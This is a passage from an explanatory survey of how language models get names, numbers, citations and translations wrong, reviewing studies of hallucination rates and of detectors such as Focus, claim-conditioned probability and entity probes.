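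Non-existent software packages were often type B. The researchers found 38% of OLMo's invented package names in its training data. For the other models, the figure ranged from 42% for GPT-3.5 to 72% for Llama 3 70B. Some were the names of private files in someone's project, old packages or parts of other packages. When a model copies such a name, the name was in its training data, so the mistake is about what the name refers to. Others may not be errors. GPT-4's list includes "win32com", a working module that users install as "pywin32", but the check accepted only names in the official package index.

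The invented meetings between historical figures were seldom type B errors. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably weren't repeating a false story. The likely cause is the prompt, which asked about a "famous meeting" as if it had happened.

These origins are less certain than the labels suggest. Of the models in the package search, only OLMo has public training data. For the others, the researchers searched collections they treated as likely sources. The samples were also small. Llama 3 70B's 72% is 21 packages out of 29, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Finding a name in the training text also doesn't prove the model got it from there.

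Invented references remain the hardest case for the theory to explain. Ravichander and colleagues asked models for references that supported false claims. GPT-4 supplied references in 48% of cases, and on average a third of the titles in those answers weren't in a large index of papers. The prompts encouraged invention, but Kalai and Vempala's argument about repetition still implies that models should have seen most real titles more than once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store every title. If so, looking up references in a database would help even if the database contained only the model's training text.

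## How well detectors find errors in names and numbers

Checking every detail against a database or the web takes time, so researchers have built detectors, programs that estimate which parts of an answer are false. Error counts from a detector are reliable only if it works about equally well on every kind of content. In an invented example, answers contain 1,000 names and 1,000 explanations, and 50 of each are wrong. The detector catches 90% of the wrong names but 30% of the wrong explanations. It also flags 10% of the correct names and 2% of the correct explanations.

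| | Names | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong and flagged | 45 | 15 |
| Correct but flagged | 95 | 19 |
| Total flagged | 140 | 34 |

Names account for half of the errors but 80% of the flags, so someone who saw only the flags would conclude that most of the models' errors are in names.

The bias can also go in the other direction. Tan and colleagues found that two small detectors built on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini model did poorly on numerical errors. Counting errors with a detector that misses wrong numbers would make numbers look more reliable than they are.

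### Likelihood and entropy

The cheapest detectors use probabilities that a model calculates anyway. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The likelihood score of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 90% scores 0.1 and one with a probability of 5% scores 3.0. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the possible tokens, whichever one it then chose:

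entropy = −Σ p log p

It is zero when one token has all the probability. Both scores are based on the idea that a model spreads its probability over several answers when it is guessing.

A correct name can score as uncertain because a sentence often has several true continuations. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. It can be about which claim to make next (someone's year of graduation or field of study), the wording ("art" or "painting"), or the fact itself ("painting", "acting" or "sculpture"). Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error, but likelihood and entropy combine all three.

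Suppose two models have written "Marie Curie was born in" and give the next word these probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 45% | 45% |
| 1867 | 50% | 0% |
| Kraków | 5% | 50% |
| Łódź | 0% | 5% |

If both models write "Warsaw", which is correct, the word has the same likelihood score (0.80) and entropy (0.86) in each. But model A's uncertainty was mostly about which of two true statements to make, while model B's was about which city was correct.

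Fadeeva and colleagues designed their own score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), to separate these cases. A second model compares the original sentence with versions that use the alternative words. CCP counts only the alternatives that mean the same as the original or contradict it, and ignores the rest. "Born in 1867" doesn't contradict "born in Warsaw", so CCP ignores it and model A's confidence becomes 45/(45 + 5), or 90%, while model B's stays at 45%. In their tests on biographies, CCP beat simpler scores for seven models and in four languages: English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

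Scores of this type can do little to detect confident mistakes. If a model has learned the wrong birthplace, it may give that town a probability of 99% every time. According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the most direct way to test for such errors is to compare the model's answer with outside evidence.

### The Focus method

In *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) proposed a method, usually called Focus, that modifies likelihood and entropy in three ways.

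First, Focus scores only keywords, which a language-processing program picks out using part-of-speech and named-entity tags. All other words score zero.

Second, it adjusts for how rare words are. It multiplies each candidate's probability by a weight that is higher for words found in fewer documents, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a rare surname a probability of 20% and "the" a probability of 80%. With weights of 8 and 0.5, the surname's adjusted probability is 80%. A rare name therefore looks less doubtful when the main alternatives are common words.

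Third, Focus adds to each keyword some of the uncertainty of the earlier words that the model attended to most when writing it. This is meant to catch errors that follow from earlier ones. In one ChatGPT biography, "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" had low likelihood scores, but Focus flagged it because it followed from an earlier false mention of a "Ukrainian club".

### Results on HalluEntity

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores on HalluEntity, their set of labelled ChatGPT biographies, in which about 15% of the units are false. These are the results when Llama 3 8B supplied the probabilities:

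| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false unit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Precision is the fraction of flagged units that are false, and recall is the fraction of false units that the detector flags. Both depend on the threshold score above which the detector flags a unit. The table gives them at the threshold that best balances the two. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.15 here, the fraction of units that are false, so likelihood's 0.17 is barely better than chance.

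In 1,000 units with 150 errors, likelihood would catch 111 errors but also flag about 500 correct units. Focus would catch 99 and flag about 160 correct units. The best threshold for CCP flagged every unit.

Part of Focus's advantage comes from the labelling rules, because Focus gives a score of zero to function words, which the rules almost always count as correct. By Yeh and colleagues' published error rates, a detector that flagged every noun, name, adjective and number would catch about 70% of the wrong words and flag about 41% of the correct ones. Its AUROC would be roughly 0.65, well above likelihood's, without using any information about uncertainty. (This estimate is for single words, while the table is for units that can be longer.)

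Yeh and colleagues found that Focus also performs differently on names than on other content. It missed few of the false named entities but flagged many correct ones, such as "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". With verbs and adverbs, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Both patterns would make a count of its flags overstate the role of names, as in the invented example.

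SAR missed more errors than likelihood or Focus for most types of named entity. It multiplies a token's likelihood score by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is removed. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the meaning of a sentence about Santa Cruz, so SAR gives the name a low score even when the name is wrong.

The set-up may also have lowered all five scores, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies and other models supplied the probabilities. If Llama gives a name a low probability, that may only mean that Llama has little information about the person. Fadeeva and colleagues had warned against this practice. Using a different or larger model made little difference, though, as the AUROC for Focus stayed between 0.74 and 0.79 across 17 models.

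Newer detectors that can consult a reference article do somewhat better. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given the article, reached an AUROC of 0.78 and an AUPRC of 0.37 on HalluEntity, about the same as Focus achieved with a much smaller model and no article. The paper's own system reached 0.80 and 0.55. It splits each sentence into short, increasingly specific facts and checks each one against the article. If the article supports "cultivated in China" but not "cultivated in northern China", the system marks only "northern".

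This method has its own bias, because it always places the error in the object of the fact. In the earlier example of someone who "founded the museum" but had only directed it, the system would mark "the museum" instead of "founded".

### Entity probes

A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error that don't show up in its output probabilities. Obeso and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity while the model writes. They used Claude 4 Sonnet's web-checked annotations, described earlier, as training labels.

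For each token, the probe takes a long list of numbers from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, since only part of it may be wrong. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also makes small trained changes to the model itself.

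The table gives the AUROC of the probes and of three uncertainty scores for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity ranks tokens in the same order as the likelihood score. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a passage varies when the model writes it ten times.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
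| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes clearly beat the other methods, even on medical questions they weren't trained on. The trivia results make every method look better than it is, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. On the long factual answers, a LoRA probe caught 72% of the false entities when its threshold was set so that it also flagged 10% of the correct ones.

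Asking the models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination worked fairly well for trivia, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89. For long answers, the AUROC was lower, at 0.58 to 0.68.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to make Llama 3.3 70B abstain on SimpleQA whenever the probe's score for a token was too high. False answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers fell too, from 21% to 10%. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for practical use.

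The probes' data is deliberately mostly about dates, people and organisations, because the prompts asked for such details and Claude checked little else. The training method adds a further bias by treating every token outside a checked entity as correct, though with a tenth of the weight. If Llama writes "founded" where "directed" would be right and Claude marks nothing, the probe is trained to treat "founded" as correct. The probe would therefore flag mostly names, dates and numbers, whatever the model tended to get wrong.

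Comparisons among those details are more reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was broadly similar for every type of entity with at least 200 examples. However, AUROC only measures how well the probe ranks false entities above correct ones of the same type. If dates tend to get higher scores than names, a single threshold will still flag dates more often.

The probes also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B. These solutions contain no names to check, so the probes seem to pick up a more general sign of error. The performance of other detectors that use internal activity varies more by subject. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best AUROC for the most severe errors was 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting.

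### Inserted errors in several languages

None of these tests shows how well detectors recognise errors that don't involve a name or number. One way to find out is to insert errors of known types into correct sentences. Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, took sentences from English, Arabic and Turkish Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-4 insert one of three types of error:

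- An entity error changes a name, place, date or object. One edit moves a birthplace from Ryazan to Moscow.
- A relation error changes how things are connected. Alan Bean lands on the Moon "after" the Apollo flights instead of "during" them.
- A sentence error replaces much of the statement. A man who escaped punishment after the monarchy returned in 1660 instead lands on the Moon.

Two native speakers per language checked the results, which left 3,116 pairs of sentences. The researchers then showed ten models the original and the edited sentence together and asked which type of error the edit contained. The table gives the percentage of each type that two of the models labelled correctly:

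| Model | Language | Entity | Relation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | English | 94.1% | 95.4% | 20.4% |
| Phi-4 | Arabic | 92.7% | 88.0% | 29.6% |
| Phi-4 | Turkish | 91.3% | 86.4% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | English | 99.3% | 94.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 95.7% | 90.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | Turkish | 97.5% | 91.2% | 47.6% |

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, recognised more than 90% of the entity errors in all three languages but only 20% to 30% of the sentence errors. The researchers inserted these errors, choosing their types at random, so the figures measure how well a model identifies such errors, not how often it makes them.

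The test is also easier than detection in one respect, because every pair contained an error and the models could see the correct version. A low score for sentence errors means that Phi-4 gave them a different label, not that it would overlook them. A model that answered "entity" every time would get a perfect score for entity errors and zero for the rest.

GPT-4o tended to label sentence errors as entity errors, which would distort any count based on its labels. The published figures imply that 545 of the 1,310 English errors, or 42%, were entity errors. GPT-4o mislabelled 245 of the sentence errors. If it labelled all 245 as entity errors, the share based on its labels would be about 60%.

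Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different test. On data that used Mishra and colleagues' error classes, GPT-4.1 mini's precision was only 22.9% for entity errors, compared with 67.9% for invented statements and 92.9% for unverifiable ones.

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, repeated the exercise with answers to questions and summaries of conversations, and added Hindi. They translated the English material automatically, and native speakers checked it. These are GPT-4o's results for the easiest and hardest types of error:

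| Language | Entity, answers | Sentence, answers | Entity, summaries | Sentence, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.1% | 74.4% | 90.1% | 67.6% |
| Arabic | 93.4% | 71.5% | 87.2% | 64.1% |
| Turkish | 92.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% | 62.1% |
| Hindi | 89.6% | 67.4% | 82.0% | 59.8% |

All 14 models labelled entity errors most accurately and sentence errors least accurately in every language, but the size of the gap was much less consistent. Phi-4 correctly labelled 65.1% of the sentence errors in English answers, three times its rate in HalluVerse25. GPT-4o had the best results in both tests, but it also helped insert the errors in Halluverse-M3, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

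The two datasets also seem to treat dates differently. In HalluVerse25, changing a birth year from 1990 to 1995 is an entity error. The formal definition in Halluverse-M3 makes dates and quantities attributes of a statement, so the same change would be a relation error. The high scores for entities in Halluverse-M3 therefore mainly reflect how well detectors find errors in names.

### Correcting for uneven detection

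Researchers can correct a count if they know how a detector performs on each type of content:

true error rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the invented example, the detector flagged 14% of the names, so the formula gives (14 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 5%. It flagged only 3.4% of the explanations, but the formula gives (3.4 − 2)/(30 − 2), which is also 5%.

The correction needs separate figures for each type, preferably from natural errors in similar text. Yeh and colleagues publish such figures by word class for three of their scores. Obeso and colleagues measured the recall of Claude's labelling on errors inserted into rewritten Wikipedia text. They caution that the inserted errors may be easier to check than natural ones. A recall figure that is too high makes the corrected error rate too low. If the detector in the example caught only 60% of wrong names,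 the corrected error rate for the same 140 flags would be 8% instead of 5%.

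## Summaries, reports and translations checked against a source

A name or number is easier to check when the user has supplied the text it should come from. For example, a model might summarise a company report that gives sales of 3.8 million euros in 2023 and 4.2 million in 2024. If the summary puts 2024 sales at 2.4 million, the model has miscopied the number. If it puts them at 3.8 million, the model has selected the wrong year's figure. If it describes a rise of 15%, the model has miscalculated the increase, which was about 10.5%. Gaps in what the model learned in training can't explain any of these mistakes, because the report gives both sales figures.

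A model can still add details that the source leaves out. If a report doesn't name the chief executive but the summary does, the model has recalled the name from memory or guessed it. Even a correct name would be a faithfulness error, of the kind that *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls a factual hallucination. Some of the studies below count these cases as errors and others don't.

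### News summaries before chatbots

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people check 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum collections. The systems that wrote the summaries predate ChatGPT. Three people judged each sentence and, if it was wrong, chose from seven types of error.

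These error types put most dates in a different category from names. In one example, the source text reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak. Replacing "Ebola vaccine" with "COVID-19 vaccine" is an entity error, while giving the approval year as 2014 is a "circumstance error", a type that covers time and place.

Errors appeared in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. In CNN/DailyMail, the most common types were entity errors and faulty references, such as a "they" that refers to nobody. In XSum, the most common were information that was not in the article and entity errors. The labels for error type are less reliable (kappa of 0.39, even for sentences that all three people considered wrong) than the judgments of whether a sentence was wrong (0.58).

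Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, traced part of the problem in XSum to the training data. The model summaries that systems learn from are often just the first sentence of the article, and the "source" is the rest. Any name that appears only in the first sentence is therefore missing from the source, so a system trained on such pairs learns to add names. Nan and colleagues removed these examples and retrained BART, a summarization model from 2019. The table shows the percentage of names that don't appear in the source:

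| Collection | Reference summaries | BART | BART after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 20.7% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Newsroom | 9.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

These are error rates, since they are shares of all the names BART wrote, but they cover only one kind of mistake. The check catches names that don't appear in the article. For example, BART once compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with "those in the UK", but the article never mentioned the UK. The check would miss a summary that swapped two people from the same article. It also accepts partial matches, so "Michelle Obama" would pass if the article mentioned only Barack Obama.

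Nan and colleagues left out dates, times and numbers because people write them in too many ways to match automatically. The low rates for names therefore can't show whether BART copied names more reliably than numbers. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) dealt with quantities separately.

### Basketball reports

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, counted mistakes in names and numbers separately. Three systems, the newest from 2020, had written 21 reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Three people who knew the sport marked every mistake, and the researchers combined their marks by majority vote. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, applied the same method to 60 reports from the same systems.

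| Type of error | 21 reports | 60 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 (44%) | 474 (39%) |
| Name | 105 (25%) | 317 (26%) |
| Other word | 80 (19%) | 334 (28%) |
| Misleading context, uncheckable or other | 28 (7%) | 89 (7%) |
| No majority | 21 (5%) | none listed |

About two-thirds of the errors were in names and numbers. But basketball reports consist largely of scores, teams and players, and neither paper counts the names and numbers that were correct, so these shares don't show that a number was more likely to be wrong than a verb.

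The counts also depend on how annotators describe a mistake. If a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points, six rebounds and seven assists that belong to Solomon Hill, an annotator could mark one wrong name or three wrong numbers. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators for the fewest corrections, so this counts as one name error. They also classed days of the week as names. Without the 128 wrong days, names would account for 16% of the errors in the larger set instead of 26%.

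Most of the 317 name errors weren't copying mistakes. Team names and days of the week accounted for 290 of them, and players' names for only 21. Many came from closing sentences about a team's next game, which the data didn't cover, so the systems guessed. Thomson and Reiter checked the reports against what happened, so a correct guess would not have counted as an error.

Number errors included both miscopied statistics and wrong calculations, but Thomson and Reiter don't count the two separately. To give a half-time score, for example, a system had to add the scores for two quarters. Some incorrect words were also numerical errors. The systems misused "double-double" 23 times. The term describes a player who reaches ten or more in exactly two statistics, so a sentence that misuses it can be wrong even if every digit is right.

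The mix of errors also differed between systems. In the larger set, the oldest system averaged 10.4 number errors and 5.9 name errors per report, and the newest averaged 5.5 and 4.7. Number errors fell from 43% to 31% of all errors, mostly because the newest system made fewer of them.

### Answers based on supplied text

Chatbots often search for relevant passages and then write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, tested how faithfully models use such material. They gave 2,965 source items to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Annotators then marked every unsupported span in the 17,790 responses. These are the percentages of responses with at least one marked span:

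| Task | All six models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from three passages | 29.1% | 4.9% |
| Summarising news | 29.8% | 7.8% |
| Describing a business from structured data | 68.6% | 28.1% |

The last task is data-to-text writing, like the basketball reports. It produced 65% of the 14,289 marked spans, but many of them did not involve names or numbers. The data listed features such as Wi-Fi and parking, and some fields were blank because the answer was unknown. Models often took a blank to mean "no". This mistake accounted for 59% of GPT-4's marked spans in the task, compared with 18% across all six models.

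Niu and colleagues found that models added unsupported information much more often than they contradicted the source. Additions make up 93% of the marked characters in answers to questions and 66% in summaries, according to counts in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026). Counting characters exaggerates the difference, though, since an added sentence may have a hundred characters and a wrong digit has one.

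RAGTruth's labels distinguish contradictions from additions and obvious cases from subtle ones, but not errors in names from errors in numbers. A misspelled name, a wrong number and a false claim that a restaurant takes reservations all count as obvious contradictions. But the dataset includes the full responses, so researchers could tag every word and calculate error rates, as Yeh and colleagues did for biographies.

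Long marked spans would make the result less precise. In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy but puts the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. A model wrote "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked all 11 words, although only the two numbers need to change. Both 20 and 32 appear in the passage, so a check that only looked for matching numbers would miss the error.

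*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a similar mistake, in which a model gave the temperature for one stage of boiling sugar as that of another. The paper identifies internal features of models that respond to unsupported names and precise numbers, but the examples it gives of them don't show how common such errors are.

Niu and colleagues gave an extra label to unsupported statements that might be correct, such as the name of a local official. These make up 13% of all marked spans and 29% of those in answers to questions. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule, any that turned out to be true would have been acceptable.

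### Errors that annotators missed

The original RAGTruth labels leave out many errors. When other annotators rechecked 408 responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then rechecked a larger set of 2,675. A language model flagged 1,546 responses where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They added 3,540 spans:

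| Type of missed error | Share of added spans |
|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25.4% |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Outside knowledge replacing the source | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

In one of the missed numerical errors, the source described an outbreak of illness that affected 95 passengers and five crew, 100 people in all, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another case, the model changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe", probably because "John Doe" is a common placeholder. Such errors are easy to miss because the wrong version looks so much like the right one.

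However, most of the missed errors weren't numerical. The most common type was a claim that went further than the source, such as calling a country a "common route" when the article described it only as the easiest way in. These percentages cover only the errors that the first annotators missed, and they count wrong numbers and faulty logic together.

Software can miss contradictions too. In answers to questions, the detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* caught 88% of the characters in obvious additions but only 14% of those in obvious contradictions, which include wrong numbers.

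Yu and colleagues relabelled the existing responses, so their results still describe models from 2023. The results suggest that GPT-4's rates in the earlier table are too low, but they don't show how often newer models miscopy a name or number. Tan and colleagues' financial dataset doesn't show this either, because it consists of inserted errors.

### Numbers in translation

A translation should keep every number in the source, so researchers can calculate an error rate by checking each one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, put random numbers into template sentences and tested two commercial translation systems and a set of research models. A translation passed if its number was exactly right, whatever happened to the other words. These are the average pass rates:

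| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Chinese | 91.2% | 88.0% |
| German | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| Nepali | 40.8% | 52.1% |

Wang and colleagues treated both Tamil and Nepali as low-resource languages, yet Tamil had the best results and Nepali by far the worst. Nepali is difficult partly because it has its own digits, which systems often try to use. One system turned 670 confirmed cases of COVID-19 into 70,700. Another dropped a digit when translating into English, so 518,889 teachers became 51,889.

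Results also varied by system. For whole numbers translated from English into Nepali, one commercial system passed 18% of the tests and the research model passed 70%. The other commercial system didn't support Nepali, so the averages for that language come from only two systems.

Translating a number often means changing its digits or punctuation. German reverses the English roles of the comma and the point in numbers. Both commercial systems translated 9,756.001 miles into German as "9.756.001", which a German reader would read as almost ten million. Chinese has a unit for ten thousand, so 7.415 million becomes 741.5 of these units. The research model wrote 74.15, a tenth of the right amount.

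Language models also have trouble translating large units. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten types of number in Chinese and English business text. Llama 3.1 8B mistranslated as many as 20% of the numbers with units such as "million" and "billion". *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) reports that, in the same tests, the 70-billion-parameter version did better than the 8B model on fractions and decimals but worse on ratios and formulas.

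Kaye tested how well five small open models translated numbers, dates and times between English and German. The best was Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. With a simple instruction to translate into English, it scored 87.9% for numbers, 74.7% for times and 64.1% for dates. The lower score for dates doesn't show that it got more of them wrong, because each item could earn one point for the right value and another for the right format. If Qwen had translated every date correctly but used English formatting for only 28% of them, it would have scored 64%.

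### Names and technical terms in translation

Names can be harder to translate than numbers because the correct translation isn't always clear from the source text. A film's official Korean title, for example, may differ from a literal translation of its English title. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) tested 13 systems on English questions from a competition on translating names. Annotators checked 50 Korean translations from each system. Of the 650 translations, 459 contained errors and 266 (41%) had a wrong name.

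Even more of the translations, 308, did something other than translate, such as answering the question. Some had both faults. The competition used sentences with many difficult names, so 41% is much higher than a user should expect for ordinary text. The counts also don't show what proportion of individual names were wrong, or how that compares with other words.

The details most likely to go wrong are sometimes common nouns rather than names. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examines three commercial models' translations of works by Galen, a physician who wrote in Ancient Greek. Experts found that the general sense and the argument usually survived even when individual terms were wrong. The paper advises readers to check words for substances, body parts and diseases, most of which are common nouns. It also suggests using the rarity of words in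 Greek texts to find passages likely to contain serious errors.

### Translations detached from the source

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) uses "hallucination" in its original sense of a translation detached from the source sentence. The output may be fluent but have little or nothing to do with the source, or it may repeat a phrase over and over. A translation whose only error is one wrong digit wouldn't count as a hallucination.

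Guerreiro and colleagues tested the M2M family of translation models, which cover 100 languages, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The M2M models produced detached translations mainly in low-resource language pairs and when translating out of English. For some pairs, the rate was well above 10%. ChatGPT failed in other ways, such as writing in the wrong language, adding extra text or not translating at all.

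These rates don't measure how often systems get names and numbers wrong. If a system replaces a whole sentence with an unrelated one, it probably loses any numbers in it too, but because of a general failure to translate. A system that never did this could still drop a digit, as in the sentence about 51,889 teachers.

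## Errors found in real use

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked real conversations between people and chatbots, whereas in most of the tests so far researchers chose the prompts. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, has 400 conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. Each conversation has two user messages and two replies.

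Annotators found hallucinations in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%) and in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4%). In 157 exchanges, the reply conflicted with facts about the world. In another 85 it conflicted with the user's request, for example by answering a different question, and in nine it was inconsistent with itself or with earlier text. Three annotators labelled the same 200 conversations and reached only moderate agreement on which replies contained a hallucination (kappa of 0.591).

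These rates describe early chatbots. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, appeared in 46% of the 400 conversations, and GPT-4 appeared in only five. Ren and colleagues left out other languages, longer conversations, programming and creative writing.

### Maths and date questions

The hallucination rate varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60.0% |
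| Dates, time and calendar | 60.0% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42.1% |
| Medicine and health | 36.4% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32.1% |
| Finance and investment | 28.1% |
| Casual conversation | 14.3% |

Ren and colleagues don't say how many conversations covered each topic. With 24 topics, the average would be about 33 exchanges per topic. At that size, the margin of error on 60% is about 17 percentage points either way, so results on maths and dates could be anywhere from slightly to far worse than those on AI models.

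The rates also count every kind of hallucination in a conversation on the topic, so they don't show how often a date or number was wrong. Many of the mistakes may have been in calculation. In one conversation, a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together, and the ball cost $0.20 more than the bat. The model set up the right equation but simplified it wrongly and didn't get the correct answer, $0.50. The question supplied every number, so the model didn't have to recall any facts. By contrast, a model that wrongly says Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1893 has failed to recall a fact. A calculator would prevent the first mistake, but preventing the second would take a source such as a biography. Some questions require both recall and calculation. To work out how old Curie was when she moved, a model has to recall two dates and subtract one from the other.

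Ren and colleagues suggest that the rates are high because models reason poorly about quantities and time. If so, the 60% rate for dates is weak evidence that models misremember dates.

### Details that have to be exact

Some details are identifiers, which point to one particular thing, such as court case citations, the numbers in academic references, web addresses and software package names. A reader can still tell roughly when someone lived from a birth year that is off by one, but an identifier with one wrong character leads to nothing or to something else. Exact quotations, such as verses of the Qur'an or hadith, leave similarly little room for error.

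A false reference can look convincing because most of its parts may be real. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes one found in a 2025 conference paper. The reference credited Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black with a 2022 article called "AI for language learning" in a well-known journal. Tsvetkov is a real researcher who co-wrote two of the studies described earlier, but the article doesn't exist. The link led to a paper by other people about a language model called Canine.

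A model can learn which researchers work in a field, what their papers' titles sound like and how a journal formats its references. That is enough to produce a plausible author and title. These patterns don't help much with the article's number, which is usually arbitrary in Kalai and Vempala's sense.

### Case citations

American lawyers identify a court decision by the volume and page where it was printed. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give an example in which that citation appears beside the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas". The number is real, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

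Researchers gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations in two legal databases. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and number didn't match.

| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |

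Newer models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, and later models cited a wider range. Citing obscure cases does not seem to explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate, though, because GPT-4o cited the least-known cases and had the lowest error rate.

These rates leave out real cases that don't support the lawyer's point. They also can't be compared directly with the result in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), where models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. That test used direct questions about federal cases, while Liu and colleagues let the models choose which cases to cite.

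### Academic references

Academic references contain both names and numbers, so they allow a closer comparison of the two. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025. Of the 176 references it supplied, 35 (19.9%) were to works that don't exist. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, covered a wider range of subjects and found that 18% of GPT-4's references and 55% of GPT-3.5's were fabricated.

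The other 141 references were to real works, but 64 of them contained errors. The table shows how often each part of a reference was wrong when GPT-4o supplied it. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication.

| Part of the reference | Wrong |
|---|---|
| Authors | 14.9% |
| Journal | 15.2% |
| Title | 15.6% |
| Year | 23.4% |
| Issue | 27.9% |
| Pages | 29.8% |
| Volume | 30.0% |
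| DOI | 37.8% |

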